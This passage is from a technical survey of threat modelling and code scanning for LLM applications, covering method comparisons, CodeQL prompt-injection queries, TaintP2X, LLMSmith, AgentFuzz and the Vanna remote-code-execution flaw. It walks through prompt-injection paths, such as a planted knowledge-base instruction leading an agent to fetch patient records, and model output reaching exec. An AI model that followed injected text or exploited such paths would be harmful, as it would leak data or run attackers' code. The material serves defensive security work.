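Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published the best available comparison of these methods in July 2026. They searched the research database Scopus in June 2025 and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to eight that described a suitable method by reading the full texts. They wanted methods that were meant for generative AI and already had a case study, but only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study requirement to include a third. The three were the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI.

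The test system is the small company's email system from the previous section, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. STRIDE-per-element would require 173 checks on this diagram, which helps explain why small companies find threat modelling laborious. The researchers analysed only the four processes that use AI (PDF processing, email processing, preparation of customer records, and report generation) and the flows in and out of them. They then matched the threats each method found to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10.

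| OWASP risk (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Not found | All 4 processes | All 4 processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | All 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | All 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
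| 5. Improper output handling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 6. Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation |

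Missing prompt injection is a serious failure for a threat-modelling method designed for AI, especially when the system being modelled reads emails from strangers. The AI-as-a-Service framework draws on older research into attacks on machine learning, such as stealing a model or working out what was in its training data.

The gaps that all three methods share are more worrying because they include improper output handling and excessive agency, which make flows 4 and 5 of the mail assistant dangerous. A team using any of these methods would learn that an email can steer the model or that the model can leak data, but might never ask what the program does with the reply. The poisoning row probably overstates the methods' coverage. OWASP uses the term for tampering with training or fine-tuning, and this company doesn't develop its own models, but the study also counted manipulated data entering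 an LLM workflow as poisoning.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including effort and whether the method had revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI, the only one with a software tool, came first on every point. ADMIn did worse on several, perhaps because the attacks on models that it lists had little relevance to a company that rents its model. This result somewhat weakens the argument that ADMIn suits users of AI better than an asset-based method does. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving human behaviour, such as staff trusting the output too much.

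The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive data as the most valuable findings. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training course and a link to their ticketing system.

The study has limits, most of which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one system, and the researchers decided which threat matched which OWASP risk. The developers never used the methods. They read a report on the results, including each method's coverage, so they already knew that ThreatFinderAI had done best when they rated it. PHANTOM-B and the 2026 STRIDE-AI came out too late for the literature search. In principle, PHANTOM-B's "over-reliance" should lead an analyst to identify excessive agency, but no comparable study has tested this.

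### A healthcare system with eight trust zones

Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a larger system, which answers medical questions from patients and doctors. A web application takes the question, and an orchestrator then plans the answer, fetches patient records, consults outside sources such as a medical knowledge base, and calls the model. The diagram has five outside parties, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows, and eight trust boundaries divide it into zones.

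They assume that components inside a zone trust one another, so the analyst concentrates on flows that cross a boundary. A follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), states that flows within a zone "were assumed secure due to mutual trust". This assumption saves a lot of work and is often reasonable in ordinary software, because two programs on the same protected server seldom attack each other.

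It works less well for text that can carry instructions. Inside the orchestrator's zone are a planner, which talks to the model, and an executor, which fetches data. Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the outside knowledge base:

1. The executor fetches the text, which crosses into the zone.
2. The planner puts the text into a prompt and sends it to the model, which is in another zone.
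3. The model's reply comes back to the planner, and the analyst duly marks it as untrusted.
4. The planner tells the executor to fetch a certain patient's record. Both are in the same zone, so nobody examines this step.
5. The executor requests the record, and the patient database receives an ordinary request from a component it knows.

The planner and executor are both working as designed, but the text that passes through them is untrusted, and entering a zone doesn't make it safer. Marking the reply as untrusted in step 3 helps only if the planner checks the reply at that step or the label stays attached in step 4. The least-trusted-text rule from the previous section would keep the label attached.

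The study also assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy, so it leaves over-reliance out of scope. However, its table of boundaries describes data going to and from the model as untrusted. These statements are compatible if the assumption concerns only medical accuracy, but an analyst could easily take it to mean that the model's replies don't need to be analysed for threats.

The follow-up study partly fixes the problem with attack trees. At the top of each tree is something an attacker wants, such as leaking patient records. Below it are the steps that lead there, some of them alternatives and some all necessary. Nagaraja and Bahsi give each risk a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and base the likelihood on the most plausible path. A tree for the mail assistant might have "read another customer's record" at the top and four necessary steps underneath:

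- the attacker's email enters a prompt;
- the model writes a query for the other customer's record;
- the database account has permission to run it;
- the program sends the result to the attacker.

Blocking any one step stops the attack. Only the second step depends on the model's behaviour, and the third is the easiest to block reliably, by limiting the account to the sender's own orders. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *MATRA*, a method that starts from the possible damage and uses attack trees to judge how likely it is. They applied it to OpenClaw and calculated how far sandboxing and minimal permissions reduce the risk from a successful injection.

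### Attack success before and after STRIDE-AI

Few of these methods come with any measure of whether a system was safer afterwards, but Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz offer one. They tested a chatbot, built on the small open model Llama-3-8b, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and included customer emails in its prompts. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times because the model's replies vary. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content.

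The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and put markers around emails so that the model would treat them as data.

This is decent evidence that the two changes helped this chatbot against these prompts. It is much weaker evidence for STRIDE-AI. Marking untrusted text is a common defence that a team could have chosen without any threat modelling, and no second team tried to secure the same chatbot without the method. A determined attacker would also write new attacks after seeing the defence, but no one did so here.

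Some details are also puzzling. Each category has 30 results, from ten prompts run three times, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives the reported 85% or 75%, so the figures are probably rounded. Both changes concern retrieved text, yet direct jailbreaks, which a user would normally type in, fell from 70% to 10%. In the paper's main example, the model's output states that administrator rights have been granted and lists users and passwords. The paper describes no user database connected to the chatbot, so the list may be fabricated. A fabricated list would still be a failure, but a much smaller one than a real leak.

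Even the 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.15 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Ten emails would bring the attacker back to 80% if the attempts were fully independent. In practice, a defence that stops one email tends to stop similar ones, but an attacker can vary the wording. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz still rate the remaining risk as medium.

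### Threat models drafted by language models

Going through dozens of elements by hand is tedious, so researchers have tried using a language model instead. The most favourable result comes from the ThreMoLIA project. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the project's tool, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules. The researchers used two applications built with deliberate security holes, so they knew what there was to find. Both tools were given diagrams and descriptions but no list of the holes.

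ThreMoLIA covered all seven known vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a cloud application, while Microsoft's tool covered four. On VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA's results depended on how much input it had to process.

| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered on VulnBank |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
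| ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| ThreMoLIA, the two previous results combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |

Ten of the 63 vulnerabilities were in the bank's AI customer support. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while the best ThreMoLIA runs found all ten. Like Microsoft's tool, ThreatFinderAI looks threats up mechanically, but it finds prompt injection because its catalogues contain it. Microsoft's tool therefore more likely failed because its library was written for conventional software than because it uses fixed rules.

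The score counts only the vulnerabilities covered and ignores false alarms, so a tool that listed every known threat would get 100%. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat without a matching vulnerability can still be valid, but someone has to read every threat the tool lists. The two public applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the design.

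Comparisons with human work have been less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists by novices and experts, for two systems using biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but performance was low overall and particularly poor on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but lacked the depth and reliability of experts.

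The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference. Practice applications contain well-known vulnerabilities that will have appeared many times in a model's training data, whereas experts add threats specific to the system they are reviewing. Expert lists are also incomplete, so a model can lose marks for a valid threat that the experts missed.

Sorting threats into the right category is a narrower task, and models have been unreliable at that too. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G mobile network threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was not consistent, and the results were not good enough to rely on.

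Newer models would probably improve on all these results. For now, the VulnBank figures support running the analysis more than once and combining the lists, since two runs that covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities covered 58 together. Whoever reviews the combined list should also check the diagram it was based on. Shostack recalls a student in a training course who called an LLM-made diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries.

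## Scanning for untrusted input that enters a prompt

A team that has listed prompt injection as a threat still has to find the lines of code where untrusted text enters a prompt. Taint analysis can find them if the analyser treats untrusted data, such as the fields of a web request, as a source and the prompt as a sink. Because the path ends before the model runs, the analyser doesn't have to predict the reply.

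The main example is CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning. Each CodeQL rule, called a "query", looks for one kind of fault. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026), that version added a query for JavaScript and TypeScript, js/system-prompt-injection, which looks for user-provided values that flow into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

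CodeQL first has to recognise a system prompt in code. Many providers' libraries take a list of messages, each with a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions or "user" for what the end user wrote. CodeQL checks the role because it determines whether the message's text is a sink. Anthropic's library has a separate field for the system prompt, which is easier to spot.

### The persona example

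GitHub's help page for the query, *System prompt injection*, uses a small chat server as its example. Each request from a visitor has two fields, `persona` and `message`. CodeQL traces the first one as follows:

1. The program reads `persona` from the web request. This is the source.
2. It stores the value in a variable.
3. It adds the variable to the end of a fixed sentence telling the model to act as a certain character.
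4. It puts the result in a message with the role "system". This is the sink.

The path has no sanitizer, so CodeQL raises an alert. The developer expected words like "pirate", but a visitor can send several sentences of instructions, and the model receives them as if the developer had written them.

The same visitor also controls `message`, which the program sends to the model in the same call. CodeQL does not flag that field because its role is "user".

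GitHub's first fix moves the persona into a separate user message, so the visitor's text still reaches the model but under a different role. The system prompt now instructs the model to adopt the persona the user provides and ignore any other instructions in it.

The second fix leaves the persona in the system prompt and checks it against an allowlist of "pirate", "teacher" and "poet". The program rejects any other value with an error before it calls the model. Only three system prompts are then possible, and the developer effectively wrote all of them.

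Both fixes clear the scanner's alert, but the first works only if the model gives less weight to user messages than to system messages. The allowlist works whatever the model does, because a hostile persona never reaches it. However, an allowlist, like MITRE's pattern check for catalogue numbers, is no use for customers' emails.

The query also covers tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to a model. In GitHub's second example, a developer inserts a visitor's topic into the description of a lookup tool. The corrected version has a fixed description and limits the topic to three values, and the program checks the topic again when the tool runs.

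Because the new query relies on roles, it can miss untrusted input that is mixed with the developer's instructions. OpenAI's older completions interface takes one free-form prompt with no roles. In version 2.26.0, GitHub moved it from the system-prompt sinks to the user-prompt sinks, which makes sense because the interface has no system prompt. But a program that uses it may combine the developer's instructions and a visitor's words in a single string. This is the weakest arrangement of all, and the query doesn't report it. The query presumably also misses cases where a developer puts the instructions and a customer's email in one user message.

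### Why user messages make a poor alarm

BazookaMusic (2026), who proposed the JavaScript query in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, also wrote a second query for untrusted text that reaches a user message. Such text is usually there on purpose, since a chatbot has to pass on what its users type, so most alerts on this flow would flag intended behaviour.

BazookaMusic therefore gave the second query a low precision rating, which keeps it out of the standard suites, the sets of queries that teams normally run. The Python versions have a longer history:

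| Query | Where the untrusted text ends up | Precision rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, system prompt | System prompt or tool description | High | In the default suite since July 2026 |
| JavaScript, user prompt | User message | Low | In no standard suite |
| Python, original query | Prompt | None (experimental) | Added in February 2026 |
| Python, system prompt | System prompt or tool description | High | Proposed in June 2026 |
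| Python, user prompt | User message | Low | Proposed in June 2026, for no standard suite |

CodeQL 2.24.1 added the experimental Python query. In *Prompt injection detection for python* (2026), BazookaMusic proposed replacing it with a pair like the JavaScript ones, and the proposal was still open in early July. The new pair does not appear in GitHub's release notes for 2.26.1, 2.26.2 or 2.26.4 (September). CodeQL was at version 2.27.2 by October, so a team with Python code should check which queries its version includes. Many AI applications are written in Python, so this is a large gap in coverage.

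BazookaMusic's trial of the proposed Python queries shows that an alarm can be accurate but not very useful. The two queries raised 86 alarms on a collection of open-source projects. An AI model reviewed the code behind each alarm and classified 84 as correct. Another was a real flow with a check that CodeQL hadn't recognised, and the last was false because CodeQL confused two unrelated classes named `GPT`.

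The user-prompt query raised 83 of the 86 alarms, and the AI reviewer considered 82 of those correct. That is a precision of 98.8% for a query with a low precision rating. The figure is so high because the scoring rules counted an alarm as correct if untrusted text reached a prompt of the reported kind, even if the developer intended this and it could do no harm. For example, 38 of the alarms came from one repository of demonstration apps, where text typed into a box went to a model as intended. Another 17 came from one research assistant and all traced back to its user's question.

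The system-prompt query raised only three alarms, too few to confirm its high rating. Two were in NewsBlur, a news reader that copies users' article-sorting criteria into the system prompt. It limits the criteria to 500 characters but doesn't check their content. The third was in a program that accepted only layout names made up of lowercase letters, digits and underscores. The AI reviewer called this alarm a "concern" and counted it as a real flow, while BazookaMusic called it a false positive, so precision on the three alarms is either 100% or 67%. The trial didn't measure recall.

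The user-prompt query is more useful for listing the data that enters user messages than for raising alerts. BazookaMusic's help text advises developers to check that all such data is intended and necessary. Its example has a field for the language of the answer, which a developer might think of as a setting rather than as untrusted input. An allowlist of four languages solves that problem. Running the query once for each new AI feature would find such fields without interrupting developers every day.

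### How far a user message protects

The first fix for the persona example assumes that the model will treat the moved text as user content rather than as a trusted instruction, which GitHub says it will. The help text for the user-prompt query is more cautious, warning that text in a user message can still override the developer's instructions, extract sensitive context or trigger tool calls.

BazookaMusic also had to decide whether a filter counts as a sanitizer. OpenAI's guardrails library can use a second model to check whether input looks like an attack. BazookaMusic doesn't accept this as protection for a system prompt, because the filter is non-deterministic. For user messages, BazookaMusic accepts it as a reasonable mitigation, while conceding that someone could misconfigure it. The objection about non-determinism applies equally to the first fix, because nothing in the code forces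 a model to respect message roles.

Tests from 2025 suggest that models often didn't follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflicted. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 3,538 examples in which instructions with different priorities either agree or conflict. All models tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models and found that separating system and user messages didn't reliably establish which instruction took priority, even in simple conflicts about formatting. The models tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of which message contained them.

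Training has helped since then. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts of this type and raised its average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. These benchmarks differ from the 2025 ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The strongest current models may do better. But even at a failure rate of a few percent, the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts.

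CodeQL also has a query for SQL injection, and in *Database query built from user-controlled sources* GitHub recommends query parameters or prepared statements. A model doesn't enforce the separation between instructions and untrusted text as a database does, which is David C's objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. The objection applies to message roles, even though they look much like query parameters in code, with instructions in one field and untrusted text in another.

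After a developer has switched to query parameters, a clean scan is good evidence that the flows CodeQL can track are safe from SQL injection. A clean scan for system prompt injection means that CodeQL found no path from a known source to a system prompt. That is evidence of good prompt structure, but the application may still be open to injection through its user messages.

Separating instructions from untrusted input is still worthwhile. Providers train their models to give system text priority, so a program that puts untrusted input there gives an attacker's text the same priority. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's results with a chatbot that marked emails as data also suggest that imperfect separation can help a lot.

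### Why the scanner may miss the email

In the mail assistant, flow 1 carries a customer's email into the prompt. Whether CodeQL can trace it depends first on how the email reaches the program, and there are several common ways:

- A mail service sends each email to the company's web server. The email arrives in a web request, which CodeQL normally treats as a source.
- The assistant logs in to a mailbox and downloads new messages. The email is then the return value of a library function, and unless CodeQL has a source rule for that function, the trace never starts.
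- One program receives the email and saves it to a database, and another reads it later. The trace may break at the database.

The sources in BazookaMusic's trial were mostly of the first type, such as web requests and the text boxes of web apps. In one case, CodeQL traced text through a database. PostHog, an analytics product, received transcripts of user interviews from an outside service, stored them, and later put them into a prompt. That is indirect injection, because an interviewee could speak an instruction that reaches the model much later. The code for both steps was in one repository. Tracing the text would be much harder if another company's software had written it to the database.

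Similarly, the call that retrieves documents looks like any other call to a search library, and the code doesn't show whether the company's lawyers or anonymous forum users wrote the text. Someone who knows the system has to decide whether to trust each document store.

Even if CodeQL recognises the email as a source, the default query won't flag it when it goes into a user message, which is where GitHub recommends putting it. The mail assistant could therefore pass the scan with flow 1 unprotected against prompt injection.

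The scan could still catch a smaller mistake, such as including the sender's display name in the system prompt so that the assistant can greet them. Senders choose their own display names, so one could enter an instruction instead. This is the same mistake as in the persona example, except that the value comes from a mailbox rather than a web request.

A custom source rule would let CodeQL find it. The rule names the mail library, the function that reads a message, and the part of the result that an outsider controls. How many false alarms it causes depends mainly on the sink:

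- With system prompts as the sink, there should be few extra alarms, because email text rarely belongs there.
- With user messages as the sink, almost every prompt in the mail assistant would trigger an alarm, and nearly all of these flows are intended.

If the rule marks the whole email object as untrusted, CodeQL may flag even the time at which the company's own server received the message, which no outsider can fill with instructions. Marking only the sender's name, subject, body and attachments avoids this. A team can also register the email as general untrusted input so that CodeQL's other queries use it. That might uncover an ordinary SQL injection through a subject line, but it would also produce more alarms to sort through.

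For the mail assistant, it is probably best to apply the custom source to system prompts on every code change, and run the noisier query for user messages only when someone adds or redesigns a prompt.

### Other scanners

Some tools don't need a source rule. *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) describes agentic-guard, a free scanner for Python agents. One of its two rules flags any system prompt that the program builds from variables at run time, wherever the values come from. This would catch the sender's name without a source rule for the mail library, but it would also flag a system prompt that includes today's date.

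Krishnegowda ran the scanner on nine open-source codebases and found, for example, command-line arguments inserted into system prompts. Many false alarms came from harmless code that only cleans up fixed text or loads it from a file. The scanner also flags prompts imported from another file in the same program, even if they never change. Krishnegowda hasn't yet measured the scanner's precision or recall.

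The other rule in agentic-guard treats tools that read emails as untrusted sources. CodeQL's web-based sources don't cover these tools. The rule recognises them by looking for phrases such as "read_email" in a tool's name or description. It may miss a tool with a vague name like "process", and it would miss the mail assistant, where ordinary code fetches the email before the model is involved.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, advertises broader coverage. Datadog engineers Green and Shah claim in *Detect vulnerabilities in LLM applications with Datadog’s AI-native SAST* that the company's scanner covers all ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list, using language models to reason about the code and then verifying each finding. They give no precision or recall figures to support these claims.

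Datadog's example of prompt injection is a program that takes a question from a web request, adds it to the words "Answer the following", and sends the result to a model. CodeQL's low-precision query is designed to report the same kind of flow. The program exists to answer the visitor's question, so the developer can't remove the flow and can fix little except the prompt's structure. Datadog's scanner may be better at separating harmful flows from intended ones, but this example doesn't show that.

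GitHub also offers a scanner driven by a language model. GitHub claims in *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) that the tool finds issues rule-based analysis can miss. For now, GitHub gives the model's findings less authority than CodeQL's. AI Scan's findings on a proposed code change are advisory and can't block a merge.

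## Scanning for model output that reaches dangerous operations

A scan for dangerous uses of model output has to treat the model's reply as the source, and operations that run code, query a database, open a file or contact another server as the sinks. CodeQL's prompt queries can't check what the program does with the reply, because they stop where text enters the prompt.

Scanners have long had rules for these sinks. CodeQL's Python rule, described in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, looks for user-provided data in database queries. A model's reply comes back from a library call, so scanners don't normally treat it as user-provided or trace it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. A scanner can cover this by adding model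 libraries to its list of sources. Snyk (2024), which sells code scanners, did so for the libraries of OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google.

The scan treats the model's reply as if it could contain anything and checks whether the surrounding code limits the damage, so it doesn't have to predict the reply. Tools built for deterministic code are well suited to this because the code after the model call is deterministic.

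### Generated chart code in Vanna

Vanna is a Python library that lets people question a database in plain language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes how the security company's researchers expected to find SQL injection in Vanna and found a more serious flaw in its charts. The flaw is CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Vanna handled a question as follows:

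1. The program passed the user's question to a function called `ask`.
2. A model turned the question into an SQL query, and the program ran it.
3. The program put the question, the query and a description of the results into a second prompt, which asked for Python code to draw a chart.
4. The program passed the model's code to `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as code.

The reply to the second prompt is the source and `exec` is the sink. Anyone who could steer that reply could run their own code on the server. Charts were on by default, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*. A developer who only wanted answers from a database also got the path to `exec`.

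Step 2 gave some accidental protection, because a reply that wasn't valid SQL caused a database error. But a valid query can contain ordinary text, and the whole query went into the second prompt, so an attacker could include an instruction in that text.

Vanna also put the user's question in the system prompt, the same mistake as in the persona example. Moving the question to a user message would fix that mistake but make `exec` no safer. Vanna passed the generated code through a function with "sanitize" in its name before running it, but JFrog's researchers still got their own code to run. A scanner that identified sanitizers by function name would have marked this path as safe.

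GitLab's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), which covers a second report of the same flaw, identifies the root cause as the lack of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can do). Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to using the library more safely.

### Tracing flow 4

In the mail assistant, a scanner would trace flow 4 like this:

1. The model library returns a reply. This is the source.
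2. The reply handler parses the reply and reads the field that contains the query.
3. It passes the query to the database library, which runs it. This is the sink.

Nothing on the path checks the query, so the scanner raises an alarm. It doesn't need a source rule for the mailbox because the trace starts at the model's output, after the model has read the email. This also means the alarm doesn't show who could exploit the flaw. Xu and colleagues model the LLM call itself to address whether a particular email can influence the query.

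Flow 5, from the model's reply to an outgoing email, is harder to scan usefully. The assistant is meant to send what the model writes, so treating the email's body as a sink would flag intended behaviour. A better sink is the recipient's address, which the program should take from its own records and never from the model.

### How TaintP2X works

He et al. built TaintP2X on Pysa, an open-source taint analyser for Python. They began with a list of 97 functions that return model output, 49 from providers' own interfaces and 48 from intermediary libraries such as LangChain.

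To find wrappers, TaintP2X searches the code for calls to these functions, including calls under an alias. It then extracts the surrounding function or class and asks a language model whether that code also returns model output. If it does, TaintP2X treats the wrapper as a new source. A company that routes every request through its own `ask_model` function wouldn't have to register that function by hand.

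At the other end are 236 sinks. TaintP2X works towards the middle from both directions. Going forward, it marks each function that receives model output, directly or through other functions. Going backward, it marks each function that can pass data to a sink. If F is the first set and B the second, the functions worth examining are

F ∩ B

In the mail assistant, suppose `ask_model` returns the model's reply and `run_query` sends its argument to the database. A function `handle_reply` that calls both would be in F and B. TaintP2X then checks whether data from the reply reaches `run_query`, since `handle_reply` might pass `run_query` a fixed query and use the reply for something else.

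A language model then removes alarms using two checks. In one, it reconstructs the prompt and drops the alarm if the prompt is entirely fixed text, which no user can control. In the other, it goes through the path function by function and assesses whether each apparent sanitizer makes the data safe.

Snyk's scanner instead treats every reply from a model library as a source, even if the developer wrote the whole prompt. This produces more alarms but also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. Suppose the mail assistant runs a fixed prompt every night to get a query that deletes old drafts. No customer can tamper with the prompt, but the model could still write a query that deletes too much. A team could give such alarms a lower priority instead of dropping them.

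### Results on known flaws

He and colleagues tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws and compared it with two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz. LLMSmith searches code for chains of function calls that end in code execution, and AgentFuzz runs the application and tries to trigger the flaw.

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 22 | 18 | 17 | 3 (could not analyse 18) |
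| SQL injection | 7 | 4 | Could not analyse | 3 (could not analyse 4) |
| Reading or writing files | 4 | 4 | Could not analyse | 0 |
| Unwanted network requests | 2 | 1 | Could not analyse | 1 (could not analyse 1) |
| Total found | 35 | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Much of TaintP2X's large lead in the totals comes from cases the other tools couldn't analyse, which account for 13 of LLMSmith's 18 misses and 23 of AgentFuzz's 28. LLMSmith covers only code injection, where it and TaintP2X, the other static tool, are almost level. Of the 12 flaws AgentFuzz could analyse, it found 7 and TaintP2X found 10.

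Broad coverage is still an advantage, since a tool can't help the developers of an application it can't process. The tools also complement each other, as LLMSmith and AgentFuzz each found two flaws that TaintP2X missed, bringing the combined total to 31 of the 35.

The relevant row for flow 4 is SQL injection, where TaintP2X found only four of seven cases. Seven is too few for a reliable rate, but a clean result for a database query deserves less confidence than the overall 77% recall suggests. The list also counts the Vanna flaw twice, because JFrog and Tong Liu, who led the work on LLMSmith, reported it separately. Counting it once gives 26 of 34, a recall of 76%.

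TaintP2X analyses only Python code, and it can lose track of data when a program loads or generates code while running, which, according to He and colleagues, real LLM applications often do.

### Precision on 4,772 repositories

He and colleagues also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public GitHub repositories that had at least 50 stars and contained both a model connection and a sensitive operation. They tested the tool with and without its language-model stages, which shows how much each stage contributes.

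| Stages in use | Alarms | Real paths | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from the 97 listed functions | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| Adding wrapper discovery | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
| Adding the check of the path and its sanitizers | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
| Adding the check for fixed prompts | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

Wrapper discovery found 16 more real paths without lowering precision, the share of reported paths that are real. The two pruning checks then raised precision from 36% (95 of 263) to 68% (78 of 114).

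It is unclear how many real paths the pruning removed, because the published counts are inconsistent. The number of real paths fell from 95 to 78, a loss of 17, but the same results table reports only four false negatives. Pruning kept 82% of the real paths if 17 is right, or 95% if four is right. On the counts above, the check for fixed prompts removed 11 false alarms but also seven real paths, which is a poor trade if a missed flaw could let someone take over a server.

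The paper's headline figure of 101 paths in 75 repositories differs from both the 114 alarms and the 78 real paths. Of the 101 paths, 74 end in code or command execution, 15 in file operations, nine in network requests, two in emails and one in a database query. The single database path could mean that few projects let a model write SQL, or that TaintP2X is weak at finding such flaws.

He and colleagues reported 40 of the cases to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. Seven is a minimum, because the other reports may have gone unanswered. They did not report the remaining cases, mostly because a warning already existed, the harm was small, or the code was only a test or demonstration.

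Some evidence supports the language model's judgements. Three security experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen paths that the model had assessed, and their agreement with it was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When He and colleagues swapped in other models, more than 91% of the path checks stayed the same. Up to 9% therefore changed, which would be about two dozen of the 263 alarms if the rate held for all of them. TaintP2X thus has the same weakness it scans for, because it trusts unpredictable model output. A team can limit the harm from wrong judgements by keeping a list of the alarms the model removed and reviewing a sample.

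### LLMSmith: call chains and manual checks

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, a tool for finding remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's server. LLMSmith starts at a function that runs code and traces its callers, then their callers, until it reaches a function meant for application developers. It doesn't track data, so a call chain shows that `exec` can run, but not that it runs what the model wrote. The researchers checked that by hand.

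This shortcut makes LLMSmith fast. It extracted 51 call chains from 11 frameworks in under a minute, and 44 of them (86%) allowed arbitrary code to run. But in the later AgentFuzz evaluation, LLMSmith produced 10 correct alarms and 332 false ones on 20 finished applications, a precision of about 3%. This is probably because frameworks contain functions made for running generated code, while finished applications contain many sensitive calls that users can't influence.

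LLMSmith also attacked 51 applications and succeeded against 17. Some applications reported running code when the model had made up a plausible result. To rule this out, LLMSmith requested results that a model couldn't easily guess, such as the hash of a random string. Any test that relies on the model's reply needs a check like this.

### AgentFuzz: running the application

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, adapted it to applications that take requests in ordinary language. Their tool, AgentFuzz, works in five steps:

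1. It uses CodeQL to find sensitive operations and the functions that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the application use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records which functions run.
4. If the request falls short, AgentFuzz rewrites it or changes a value to satisfy a condition in the code, then tries again.
5. When a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives there.

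AgentFuzz reported 34 new flaws in 14 of the 20 applications, and all of them were real. Running the program also solves a problem for static analysis, which is that an agent often looks up a tool by the name in the model's reply, so the code contains no direct call to follow. Such indirect calls caused nine of LLMSmith's 25 misses on these applications, and they are one reason for building graphs specific to agents. LLMSmith missed the other 16 because its list of sinks had only three functions.

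AgentFuzz takes much more time and money than a static scan. It needed 69 hours of processor time for the 20 applications, or about two hours per flaw, and up to $6.90 in model fees per application. Someone also had to prepare each application by hand. This is practical for one important product but hard to repeat across thousands of repositories.

AgentFuzz may also miss more than its reported recall of 97% suggests. That figure comes from a list of 35 flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. Its developers also reviewed 83 of the sensitive calls where the tool had found nothing, and one was vulnerable. AgentFuzz had tested 828 calls, which leaves 794 without a finding. If one in 83 of those is vulnerable, the tool missed about ten flaws and its recall is

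34 / (34 + 794/83) ≈ 78%

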